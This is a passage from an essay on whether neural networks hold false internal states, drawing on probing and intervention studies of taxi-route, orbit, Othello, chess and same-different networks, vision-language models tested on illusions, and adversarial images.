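In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal states of the random-walk network and found systematic errors. For each intersection, they averaged the internal states that occurred when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction *u* for that intersection. On new routes, these averages identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. The labels came from the taxi's actual location, so Beckmann and colleagues could not rearrange them to make the map look better.

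They also tested whether the network uses these directions. When the taxi had reached an intersection *X*, they changed the state *h* to *h* + 1.5*u*(*T*) − 1.5*u*(*X*), where *T* is another intersection one move from the destination. If later layers use these directions to locate the taxi, the network should choose the move that leads from *T* to the destination. It did so in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with none when they left the state unchanged and 8 percent when they used the directions of random intersections.

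The evidence about streets is good but weaker. Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction and gave the network a legal move. For 76.6 percent of the streets they tested, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. A linear probe found the correct next intersection in 89.2 percent of cases. Some of the remaining cases may be real errors in the map, and others may be faults in the tests.

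A linear probe could also read the latitude and longitude of intersections from their directions almost perfectly, but Beckmann and colleagues say they did not show that the network uses this geographical layout. By Williams's standard, they have shown that the network represents which moves lead where, but not yet that it represents where the intersections are.

The network makes errors because it has to fit directions for thousands of intersections into a limited space, so they overlap. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, compared with about 90 for unrelated directions. Late in a long route, with the destination still far away, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the direction of another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a move that is legal at the other intersection but not where the taxi is. Most training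 routes began about nine moves from the destination, while the routes used to redraw the map typically had to cover 32 moves. Strengthening the true position's direction after every move raised the proportion of routes with no illegal moves from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

In Cummins's terms, the map is mostly accurate, but the network misapplies it. The target is the taxi's current position, and the content is another intersection. This is a very clear case of a false internal state, but it doesn't cover all the failures. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest direction was that of a wrong but related intersection. In another quarter, the true intersection was still the strongest, but weaker signals from others led the network to make an illegal move. It seems better to call this second kind of state inaccurate than false.

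Most of these errors are harmless. The network represents intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions, so when it confuses two intersections, its next move is usually legal at both. It then often recovers its true position from its earlier states.

In the two networks trained on shortest paths, the same method could read the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for only 12.7 percent and 17.1 percent of intersections, and probes found the correct next intersection in fewer than a quarter of cases. Vafa and colleagues had reported that a trained probe identified the current intersection in over 90 percent of examples from these networks, so the networks do contain information about position. But they don't seem to have a stable state for each intersection with consistent streets between them, which is closer to having no street map than to having a false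 one. They do have usable information about the direction of the destination, which may be most of what they need on an ordinary route.

The training objective also affects the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested networks on the taxi task after training them to predict their own next internal state as well as the next move. When Beckmann and colleagues examined such a network, a probe found the correct next intersection in 94.8 percent of cases, compared with 81.9 percent for a network of the same size trained only to predict moves.

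### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions also learns the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

They then trained the network further to give the force on each planet, using 1 percent of the true forces as examples, but it did this badly. In a larger version of the test, they used a computer program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense. In one, the force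 was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The results are good evidence that the network doesn't organise its predictions around Newton's law, and so that it has no map of forces. The formulas don't show that the original network had a false theory of gravity, because it had no training on forces and the formulas summarise what it produced after further training. A program that searches for formulas will also return one even when there is no law to find.

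The network does have a rough map of positions. It receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, each with its own learned list of numbers. Before training, these lists contain no information about which symbols stand for neighbouring positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for a direction along which the learned lists follow the true coordinates, and got an *R*² of only about 0.86. By their account, a circular orbit turns into four fuzzy clouds of points. Since we know which position each symbol stands for, this looks like an inaccurate map.

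But the network's predictions are too accurate for it to depend on this map. An *R*² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of √0.14, or about 37 percent of the spread of the coordinates. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, so this error is about 11 times that distance. The predictions have a typical error of less than 1 percent of their spread. Later layers must therefore get more precise positions out of the same symbols. Liu and colleagues mention that the symbols may store these positions in a form that a linear probe can't capture. If so, only the probe's reading of the map is inaccurate, and the network represents the planet's position correctly.

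Liu and colleagues also trained new networks on single planets, this time giving the coordinates as ordinary numbers. When a network could use only the last two positions, linear probes could read the force on the planet from its internal states almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. When it could use the last 100, the *R*² for the force fell to about 0.9, but probes could read the size and shape of the whole ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998. The second network made better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian, because Newton explained orbits by forces, and the second Keplerian, because Kepler described them as ellipses.

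The planets in the Keplerian network's data do move in ellipses, so the network isn't wrong about gravity, just as a road map that leaves out the hills isn't wrong about them. The probes also don't show that either network uses the quantities the probes read to make its predictions, because Liu and colleagues did not change those quantities inside the networks to see whether the predictions would change to match.

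## How interventions can show that a network acts on a wrong inner state

An intervention means setting an internal state to a chosen value and observing what happens downstream. Changing the ellipse encoded in the Keplerian network's states would be an example.

A state can mislead a system only if some later part of the system responds to it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. A state in its brain may carry detailed, easily readable information about the texture of the walls without affecting where the rat goes. If that state didn't match the actual texture, the rat would still take the same path. Someone who thinks content doesn't depend on use could still call the state inaccurate, but the inaccuracy wouldn't explain any of the rat's wrong turns.

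### Three conditions and their tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions under which a language model's internal states represent a property of a text, such as whether a noun is singular. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the states must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from existing theories of representation, including Shea's, and turns each into a test.

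The test for *information* is the familiar one of training a probe to predict the property.

To test for *use*, a researcher removes some of a state's information about the property, then checks whether the model does worse at its task in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If later layers rely on a state to tell that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both words close to 50 percent. If the model instead switched to "was" 99 percent of the time and "were" 1 percent, the edit must have disturbed something else, since the model would still be choosing the singular.

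To test for *misrepresentation*, a researcher can correct a state and check whether the network's output improves. We can call this the repair test. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects one of its states represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher moves that state towards values that probes classify as "noun" and leaves everything else as it was. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the state misrepresented the word.

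Both kinds of edit are hard to make cleanly. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use a state, so an edit that changes one probe's prediction may not affect them. Harding therefore requires the edit to have its intended effect on every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. The same list of numbers also carries information about many other properties, so an edit to a word's part of speech might scramble information about the structure of the whole sentence. She proposes training probes for other properties too, and checking that the edit hardly changes their predictions. Researchers can only approximate this, because they can't train a probe for every property.

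*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes, and it does seem to add little as a condition for counting as a representation. Once we know that a model uses a state, we can usually set that state to a wrong value, which shows that it could misrepresent. The repair test instead checks whether an unedited state is actually wrong.

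In Harding's approach, what a model represents also depends on the task the researcher chooses, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats as undesirable. The choice does affect the repair test. Changing a state from "Sydney" to "Canberra" improves the output if the task is to answer questions truthfully, but makes it worse if the task is to predict the next word in a text that gets the capital wrong.

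### Same or different

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard ask what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" for two circles followed by two squares, because the items match in both pairs, and "no" for two circles followed by a square and a circle.

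A simple circuit can do this with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, one for each item. An intermediate variable *B*₁ is "same" if *A*₁ and *A*₂ match and "different" if they don't, and *B*₂ does the same for *A*₃ and *A*₄. The output *C* is "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ have the same value.

A network could give all the right answers without working like this. According to the theory of causal abstraction, the circuit describes the network only if interventions on both have matching effects. We need a rule *τ* that translates the network's states into values of the circuit's variables, and a rule *ω* that pairs each intervention *i* on the network with one on the circuit. Then, for every intervention in the chosen set,

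*τ*(Run(network with *i*)) = Run(circuit with *ω*(*i*))

For example, if we force the network into the state we translate as *B*₂ = "different", its output has to change exactly as the circuit's output does when we set *B*₂ to "different".

The following invented network is a simplified version of one that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand. A circle is 0, a square is 1, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Two units compare the first pair and two compare the second:

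*a* = *f*(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *b* = *f*(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *c* = *f*(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *d* = *f*(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

If a pair matches, both of its units are 0. If not, one of them is 1. The output is the absolute difference between *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, where 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". We translate *c* = *d* as *B*₂ = "same" and *c* ≠ *d* as *B*₂ = "different", and do likewise for *a* and *b*.

Now suppose training left one weight wrong, so that *x*₄ has no effect on *c*, and *c* is simply *f*(*x*₃).

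| Second pair | *c* | *d* | *B*₂ | Actual relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle, circle | 0 | 0 | same | same |
| square, circle | 1 | 0 | different | different |
| circle, square | 0 | 1 | different | different |
| square, square | 1 | 0 | different | same |

When the network receives two circles followed by two squares, *a* + *b* is 0 and *c* + *d* is 1, so the output is 1 ("no"), but the right answer is "yes". If we set *c* to 0, which makes *B*₂ "same", the output becomes 0, which is correct. The state therefore passes Harding's test for misrepresentation.

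We could also have fixed the answer by setting *a* to 1. Both pairs would then count as "different", and the output would again be "yes". But this edit would make a true state false, which cancels the other error. An edit therefore counts as a repair only if it improves the output and also moves the state towards the truth.

Two errors that cancel out can also hide a false state. If the units for the first pair had the same fault, the network would correctly answer "yes" to two pairs of squares, although both of its intermediate states would be wrong. Correcting only one state would make the answer wrong. Harding acknowledges that misrepresentation doesn't always harm performance, and recommends looking for it where the model fails.

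### When the algorithm almost fits

The faulty network carries out the circuit except when the second pair is two squares. In the table, *c* and *d* are equal only when both items are circles. If we replace *B*₂ with a variable that means *neither item is a square*, the network follows the new algorithm without exception, and its state is right about the two squares.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this problem for networks that a circuit describes nearly but not perfectly. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents an input that doesn't fit the description. But they point out that saying so depends on preferring the less accurate algorithm to one that fits exactly. They suggest two possible reasons for this preference. The larger system might treat the network's response as a mistake and tend to correct it, as in Buckner's theory, or the less accurate algorithm might be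 simpler and so more useful for prediction.

The rest of the network is a better guide to what this state means than simplicity, since *neither item is a square* is at least as simple as *the two items are the same*. The output compares this state with the one for the first pair, which does track sameness. If this state also means *same*, the comparison is a sensible way to do the task, and it explains why the network gives the correct output for 12 of the 16 possible inputs. If it means *neither item is a square*, the comparison has no obvious purpose, and the network succeeds only because two circles happen to be the same.

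Setting *c* to 0 changes the answer from "no" to "yes" on either reading, so the repair doesn't show which reading is right. On the first, we have replaced a false state with a true one, while on the second we have replaced a true state with a false one and got a better answer by luck. The test shows that this value of the state caused the wrong output, but we have to assume that we assigned the right content to the state. If we did, the network gave a wrong answer because one of its states was false.

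A more general worry is that researchers have too much freedom in choosing the translation *τ*. In trained networks, a variable like *B*₂ rarely corresponds to particular units. Geiger and other colleagues found the same-different circuit in one trained network only after rotating the space of a layer's possible states, which amounts to looking for directions instead of single units. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions every network that solves a task carries out every algorithm for it. With that much freedom, finding an algorithm in a network would be no evidence that it represents anything in particular, rightly or wrongly.

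Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result but deny that every such description is a good explanation. The proof relies on very complicated translations, which Sutter and colleagues had trouble finding in practice even though they knew the translations existed. A good explanation should also predict what a system does with new inputs. If a child who can compare circles and squares really has a state for sameness, she should be able to compare an arrow pointing up with one pointing down. If she can't, the state represents sameness only within a narrower range. Adding triangles would test the faulty network in the same way, although the result would mean little unless two triangles set *c* and *d* consistently.

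This seems the right response, though it means researchers need evidence from outside the original experiment to decide what a state represents. Before they use a translation to call a state false, they should show that it works on inputs other than those they fitted it to.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known interventions on an inner model involve Othello-GPT, the network trained only on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Which moves are legal depends on which discs have changed colour so far, and the list of moves doesn't record that.

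Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. They also trained a version without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

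A probe could read the board from the network's states, but this didn't show that the network used it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the board. They chose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. If *L* is the mismatch between the board the probe reads from a state *x* and the board they want, they changed the state to

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *α* sets the size of the step. This is the method that trains networks, except that it changes the state and leaves the weights alone.

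Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, the move no longer traps anything in that row and is illegal unless it traps discs in another direction. After edits of this kind, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the actual one.

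The researchers had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers also draw on states from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the states to scratch paper that many layers read from and write to, so one layer may be enough to read the board but not to control it.

In effect, these experiments gave the network a false inner board. The list of moves hadn't changed, so the actual position was the same as before, but the network chose moves to suit a different one.

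*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a weakness in the first experiments, which was that the probes were flexible enough that they might have been computing the board state themselves. Simple linear probes had error rates above 20 percent. Nanda and colleagues resolved this in 2023 by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes could then read the board, and edits along the directions the probes found changed the moves in the same way.

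Because the players alternate, a black disc is *mine* on one turn and *yours* on the next. If the network tracks *mine* and *yours*, no single direction can represent *black* throughout a game.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much the choice of labels affects a probe's accuracy. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares was right 74.5 percent of the time. By the paper's figures, a method that uses only where the players placed their discs, and ignores colour changes, would do better, at about 80 percent. A linear probe for mine, theirs and empty was right 98.6 percent of the time. Someone who trusted the first probe would have thought that the inner board was wrong about a quarter of the squares, when most of the errors came from the researchers' choice of labels.

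Other recent work broadly supports the claim that the network has an inner board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) cautions that probes can pick up spurious correlations, and uses another method to assess seven kinds of language model retrained on the game. It presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. If so, an illegal move could come from a wrong board or from applying the rules badly to a correct one.

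### Do a network's own mistakes come from a wrong board?

The edits show that a false representation of the board can make the network choose illegal moves, but they don't show that this is why it makes illegal moves without edits.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how much total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves in normal play. The total is small but grows during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. The network's most probable move can still be legal nearly every time, because this figure is the sum over all illegal moves.

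Cao and colleagues sorted illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that only the opponent could make. Each kind suggests a possible false state, such as representing an occupied square as empty or misrepresenting whose turn it is. Probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and the kinds of violation from each other, but Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work. To show that an error in the inner board caused a particular illegal move, someone would have to find a wrongly represented square that makes the move look legal, correct that square, and check that the network stops favouring the move.

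There is some reason to think that the network's errors about individual squares are usually harmless. The best of Li and colleagues' probes misclassified about one square per board, yet the network's top predicted move was illegal only once in 10,000 predictions. Either most of those errors came from the probe, or the network often represents a square wrongly without this affecting its choice of move. For example, an error about a disc in one corner may have no bearing on a good move in another.

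Networks trained on championship games make more mistakes. Li and colleagues found that such a network chose an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time, and that probes misread at least 9.4 percent of squares. Expert players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so their games give a network little help in telling the two apart. The illegal moves may come from this rather than from a worse inner board. Cao and colleagues also cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a championship-trained network can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same position. Such a network may have no consistent inner board that could be wrong.

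Chess provides more direct evidence against the simple explanation. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games and had a program play white against each of them, trying to provoke an illegal reply. One version of the program always chose the legal move that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. This should cause more illegal replies than random play if the networks rely on the board that the probe reads, but it caused fewer in all 12 networks trained on random games. Against one network trained on 10 million games, the program provoked an illegal reply in 54 percent of games, compared with 67 percent when it moved at random and 97 percent when it chose moves after which the network gave an illegal reply the highest probability.

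Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the boards that probes extract have no causal role in predicting the next move. That may be too strong, because their probes read only the last layer, and a network could have used a board in its middle layers and no longer need it by the last. Also, a move that confuses the probe doesn't necessarily give the network a false board. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a misread board explains an illegal move.

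The same caution applies to chatbots that talk about chess. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) found that open-weight language models often say that pieces are on squares where they aren't, and interpreted this as a sign of weak internal representations of the board. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoid such errors but lose track of the position after several imagined moves. Both problems could come from a false internal representation of the board or from having none at all, and only an intervention could distinguish these explanations.

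The network trained on random taxi routes comes closest to passing the repair test for mistakes that nobody planted. Strengthening the direction for the taxi's true intersection removed about two-thirds of the routes with illegal moves. Some of these failures may not have come from false states, because strengthening that direction could also help when it was already the strongest. But the evidence for what the directions represent is unusually good, because Beckmann and colleagues had worked this out from ordinary routes and tested it with separate edits.

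## Whether image-recognition networks misperceive

An image recogniser receives a pattern of light from real objects, much as an eye does, whereas the Othello and taxi networks received symbols that someone had prepared. If any network can make the kinds of mistake that people make in perception, an image recogniser should be able to.

### Wrong labels, illusions and hallucinations

An image-recognition network that labels a picture of a fox "dog" has misclassified it, which is an error in the output. The network may have misrepresented the animal's ears and tail, or it may have represented them correctly and made an error only in the last layer.

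Illusions and hallucinations are errors in how things appear. In an illusion, someone sees a thing that is there but sees it as having a property it lacks. The Müller-Lyer figure, for example, consists of two equal lines with fins on their ends. The line whose fins open outwards looks longer, and it still looks longer after people have measured both. In a hallucination, someone seems to see a thing that isn't there at all. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, adds that illusions arise predictably, as side effects of a system that is usually right, whereas hallucinations don't occur reliably in response to anything outside. (People also call a chatbot's false statements hallucinations, but those need not involve perception.)

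By this standard, an ordinary image recogniser cannot hallucinate. Baker and colleagues remark that it is unclear what sensory data a hallucination would be a function of, but a recogniser's weights are fixed, so its states are always a function of the image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes the nearest case, in which networks confidently label images that look like nonsense to people. A network gives the same image the same label every time, so this is more like seeing a face in a cloud than hallucinating.

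An illusion seems possible, but only if the network has a state that attributes a property to the thing in the picture. A state that just registers the pixels couldn't be wrong about that thing.

### The same colour in sun and shade

Suppose a sheet of white paper reflects 80 percent of the light that falls on it, and a lump of charcoal reflects 8 percent. If 100 units of light fall on the paper in the shade and 1,000 units fall on the charcoal in the sun, both send 80 units to the eye, yet people see the paper as white and the charcoal as black. The paper still looks white when it is moved into the sun, where it sends ten times as much light to the eye. Psychologists call this ability colour constancy. People have similar constancies for size and shape, so a car doesn't seem to shrink as it drives away.

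The American philosopher Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that perception begins with such constancies. A system that responds only to the amount of light reaching it registers a stimulus but doesn't perceive anything, and its state cannot be wrong about the paper. If a system can track one surface colour through changes of light, we have to mention the surface to explain what the system does. Its state can then be inaccurate, as when a black disc lit by a hidden lamp looks white.

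Like Cummins, Burge holds that accuracy is different from biological success. He therefore rejects theories that derive a state's content from what was useful to the animal's ancestors. His view implies that a network's state isn't accurate just because it helped lower the training error. It also suggests looking for a state that stays the same for one surface as the lighting changes, a test that doesn't require knowing how the network was trained.

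Constancy helps settle whether a state represents a surface or only the light coming from it. It doesn't settle whether the horse unit means *horse* or *horse or cow at night*, because a unit could respond to both animals at every distance and angle.

The evidence on constancy in networks is limited. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran more than 200 tests, based mostly on photographs and videos, on 155 vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The models averaged 72 percent on shape, 59 percent on colour and 58 percent on size. The best, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, exceeded 90 percent. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size.

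These scores measure the models' answers, and a model may call a plate seen from the side round because it has learned from text that plates are round. The researchers leave open whether the models have real constancy or only reproduce regularities in their training data. Plain coloured cards would make a better test, since only the picture reveals their colour. A researcher could look for an internal state that stays the same for one card as the lighting changes, then alter that state and see whether the model names a different colour.

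### Showing illusions to chatbots

Constancy can produce illusions. In the checker-shadow picture, two squares of a chessboard are printed in the same grey, but one appears to lie in the shadow of a cylinder, and people see it as paler. On a real board it would be paler, because a surface in shadow has to reflect a larger share of the light that reaches it to send the same amount to the eye. So people are wrong if their target is the ink, but right if it is the board in the picture. If a network gives the same answer, we need to know its target before we can call it wrong.

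Another difficulty is that the classic illusions are famous, so a model that says the Müller-Lyer lines are equal may have recognised the figure and recalled the textbook answer. To test for this, Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, altered ten well-known illusions so that they were no longer illusions. For example, he drew arrows whose shafts were obviously different lengths, and replaced a drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these pictures as illusions. The models also reported illusions in some very simple pictures that Ullman had included only to check that they could answer basic questions.

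Some later models had a similar problem. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions and on altered versions that reversed the right answer. They asked each question in two forms, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and required correct answers to both. GPT-5 was right about 91.7 percent of the original illusions but only 4.5 percent of the altered ones. When they removed the misleading parts, such as the circles surrounding the two being compared, GPT-5 scored 96.6 percent on the original versions and 52.2 percent on the altered ones.

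The paper concludes that GPT-5's memory of the famous figures overrides what is in the picture. This explains why the drop was twice as large when the misleading parts were present. But GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the altered pictures without those parts, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The paper attributes the failures of some Qwen models mainly to poor visual processing, and those of Claude Opus 4.1 to a competition between memory and perception.

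If GPT-5's visual states represent two circles as unequal and it answers from memory that they are equal, it hasn't misperceived them. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) examined responses from models including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attributes most of their errors on illusions to an initial visual mistake rather than bad logic. But this evidence comes from written responses, and a model's statement that two lines are equal could also come from memory. The same analysis found cases where a model described the picture correctly, then expressed doubt about that description because the picture didn't fit what it had learned.

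*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) separates some of these possibilities, using 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some drawings showed the normal illusion, some reversed the misleading parts so that they favoured the other answer, and some left those parts out. When asked which line is *actually* longer, or an equivalent question for the other figures, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 percent of the time. When asked which line *looks* longer, it usually gave the illusory answer, and it did so nearly nine times in ten even when the prompt had just stated the truth.

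A model might simply prefer the word "top". Watanabe therefore took only the answers that named a side and calculated

*D* = *n*(illusion) / (*n*(illusion) + *n*(other))

where *n*(illusion) is the number that named the side the illusion favours, and *n*(other) is the number that named the other side. Reversing the fins moves the illusion to the other line, so a model that always answers "top" gets a *D* of 0.5. Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, got 0.85 after being told the truth, while Haiku with reasoning off got 0.55, close to chance. Sonnet's answers depended on the misleading parts for 16 of the 25 illusions.

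This closely resembles human vision, in which the lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, so the person's visual state conflicts with their belief. Sonnet may have such a state too, or it may have learned how people describe such pictures, and Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't distinguish these explanations. Sonnet's answer isn't an error if "looks longer" means "looks longer to people".

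The drawings without the misleading parts produced clearer errors. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which should remove the effect, but the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100 percent of answers. They also reported movement or shimmering in altered versions of two patterns that normally seem to move. These answers are wrong even as descriptions of what people see, though Watanabe relied on earlier research about what people see and didn't test anyone. The errors probably don't come from an illusion, because the part of the picture that causes it is missing. In a preliminary check, the illusion's name and usual answer appeared in summaries of the models' reasoning before the models replied.

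The results don't show that newer models have overcome GPT-5's problem. Sonnet detected real differences of 10 percent almost every time, but only in drawings without the misleading parts. Watanabe didn't test a famous figure with its fins in place and lines of different lengths.

None of these experiments looked inside a model. To show that a network undergoes the Müller-Lyer illusion, researchers could use plain lines to find a state that represents length. If that state had a higher value for a line with outward fins than for an equally long line with inward fins, and correcting it changed the network's answer, the network would have a false state about the lines.

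### A panda labelled "gibbon"

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a network's answer. In the best-known example, a network labelled an altered picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

Buckner notes that an altered image that misleads one network often misleads others, which may even give it the same wrong label. That would be surprising if each network had learned its own accidental quirks of the training images. Researchers first suspected that networks had learned such quirks, which would make their responses to altered pictures meaningless.

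*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the networks are responding to real patterns that people don't use. Suppose a network has to separate cats from dogs, and let *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature *f* gives each picture *x* a number, such as a measure of how pointed the ears are, scaled so that the average over all pictures is 0. The feature is *useful* if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above 0, so it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is *robust* if the average of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) is still above 0 when someone picks, for each picture, the small change *δ* that makes *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) lowest.

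Suppose ear shape adds 1 to a network's score for "cat" over "dog" for a typical cat, and the most damaging small change to the image lowers this to 0.9. A very faint texture might also add 1, but fall to −2 after such a change. Both features help to identify ordinary cats, but only the texture can be made to indicate a dog by a change too small for people to notice. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and not robustness, so it does not favor ear shape over the texture.

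To test whether such faint patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each picture in a training set so that an ordinary network put it in a different category. They then relabelled the pictures to match the network's mistakes. A picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat was now labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person. They trained new networks on the relabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

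| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new category chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from visible shapes would do worse than guessing. The fixed rule might label every dog "cat", for example, and such a network would then label ordinary dogs "cat" too. The new networks must have learned mostly from something in the altered pictures that people can't see and that also helped the networks recognise real cats.

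Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard adversarial images as a human-centred problem, since a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a network than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. The same image misleads several networks because they have learned the same patterns.

The network has still made a mistake, because the altered picture still shows a dog and "cat" is the wrong label. But the experiment suggests that an earlier state may be correct. If that state represents the faint pattern, it is correct, because the pattern is there, and the error comes later, when the network treats the pattern as a sign of a cat. If the state represents *cat*, it is false. As with the frog and the pellet, Neander's theory favours the pattern and Millikan's favours *cat*.

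### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner accepts that the patterns aren't noise but warns against concluding that they are real features of cats. They could be artefacts, products of how a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It helps locate the sun, but there was no bright disc in the air. When Buckner lived in Germany, cycling through a certain forest on sunny days reliably gave him a visual migraine, a jagged, shimmering shape that spreads across the field of view. The shape perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

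He doesn't conclude that the patterns are artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that people can't. What counts as an artefact also depends on one's purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

Buckner suggests studying the same data with different methods, because an artefact of one method should not show up in the others. Buckner also suggests intervening. For example, taking migraine medication would remove the jagged shape but change nothing in the forest.

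Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a test much like the first. They trained networks in several ways on two sets of pictures, one that kept mainly the robust features and one that kept mainly the faint patterns. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, networks trained with labels on the faint patterns reached 65 percent of the accuracy that training on ordinary pictures gave. Networks that learned without labels, by matching different views of the same picture, reached only 7 percent of that accuracy, and networks that learned to restore noisy pictures reached 14 percent. With robust features, all three kinds of network reached between 77 and 88 percent.

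They conclude that the patterns are shortcuts specific to training with labels. That supports the artefact reading, but not conclusively. A network trained without labels may not retain a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting a label, so its failure to use the pattern doesn't show that the pattern has nothing to do with cats.

There also seem to be two kinds of adversarial image. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with similar results. They also studied altered images that mislead one network but hardly affect others trained in the same way from different random weights. When they flipped, cropped or recoloured these images at random, the network went back to the correct label about 86 percent of the time, while images that misled it through shared patterns kept their wrong label about 95 percent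 of the time. The older view seems right about the first kind, where the network has a blind spot and no predictive pattern in the picture justifies its answer.

Faint patterns can also cause errors in unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to these patterns. Even networks that are highly robust to adversarial images remain severely mismatched with human perception, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

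### Wrong in the same way every time

Buckner's migraine was a useful sign of the forest even though nothing in the forest looked like it. Some philosophers think much of ordinary perception works this way. Perhaps nothing really has the colours we see, and surfaces only reflect light of various wavelengths. If so, we are wrong in the same way every time we see a tomato as red.

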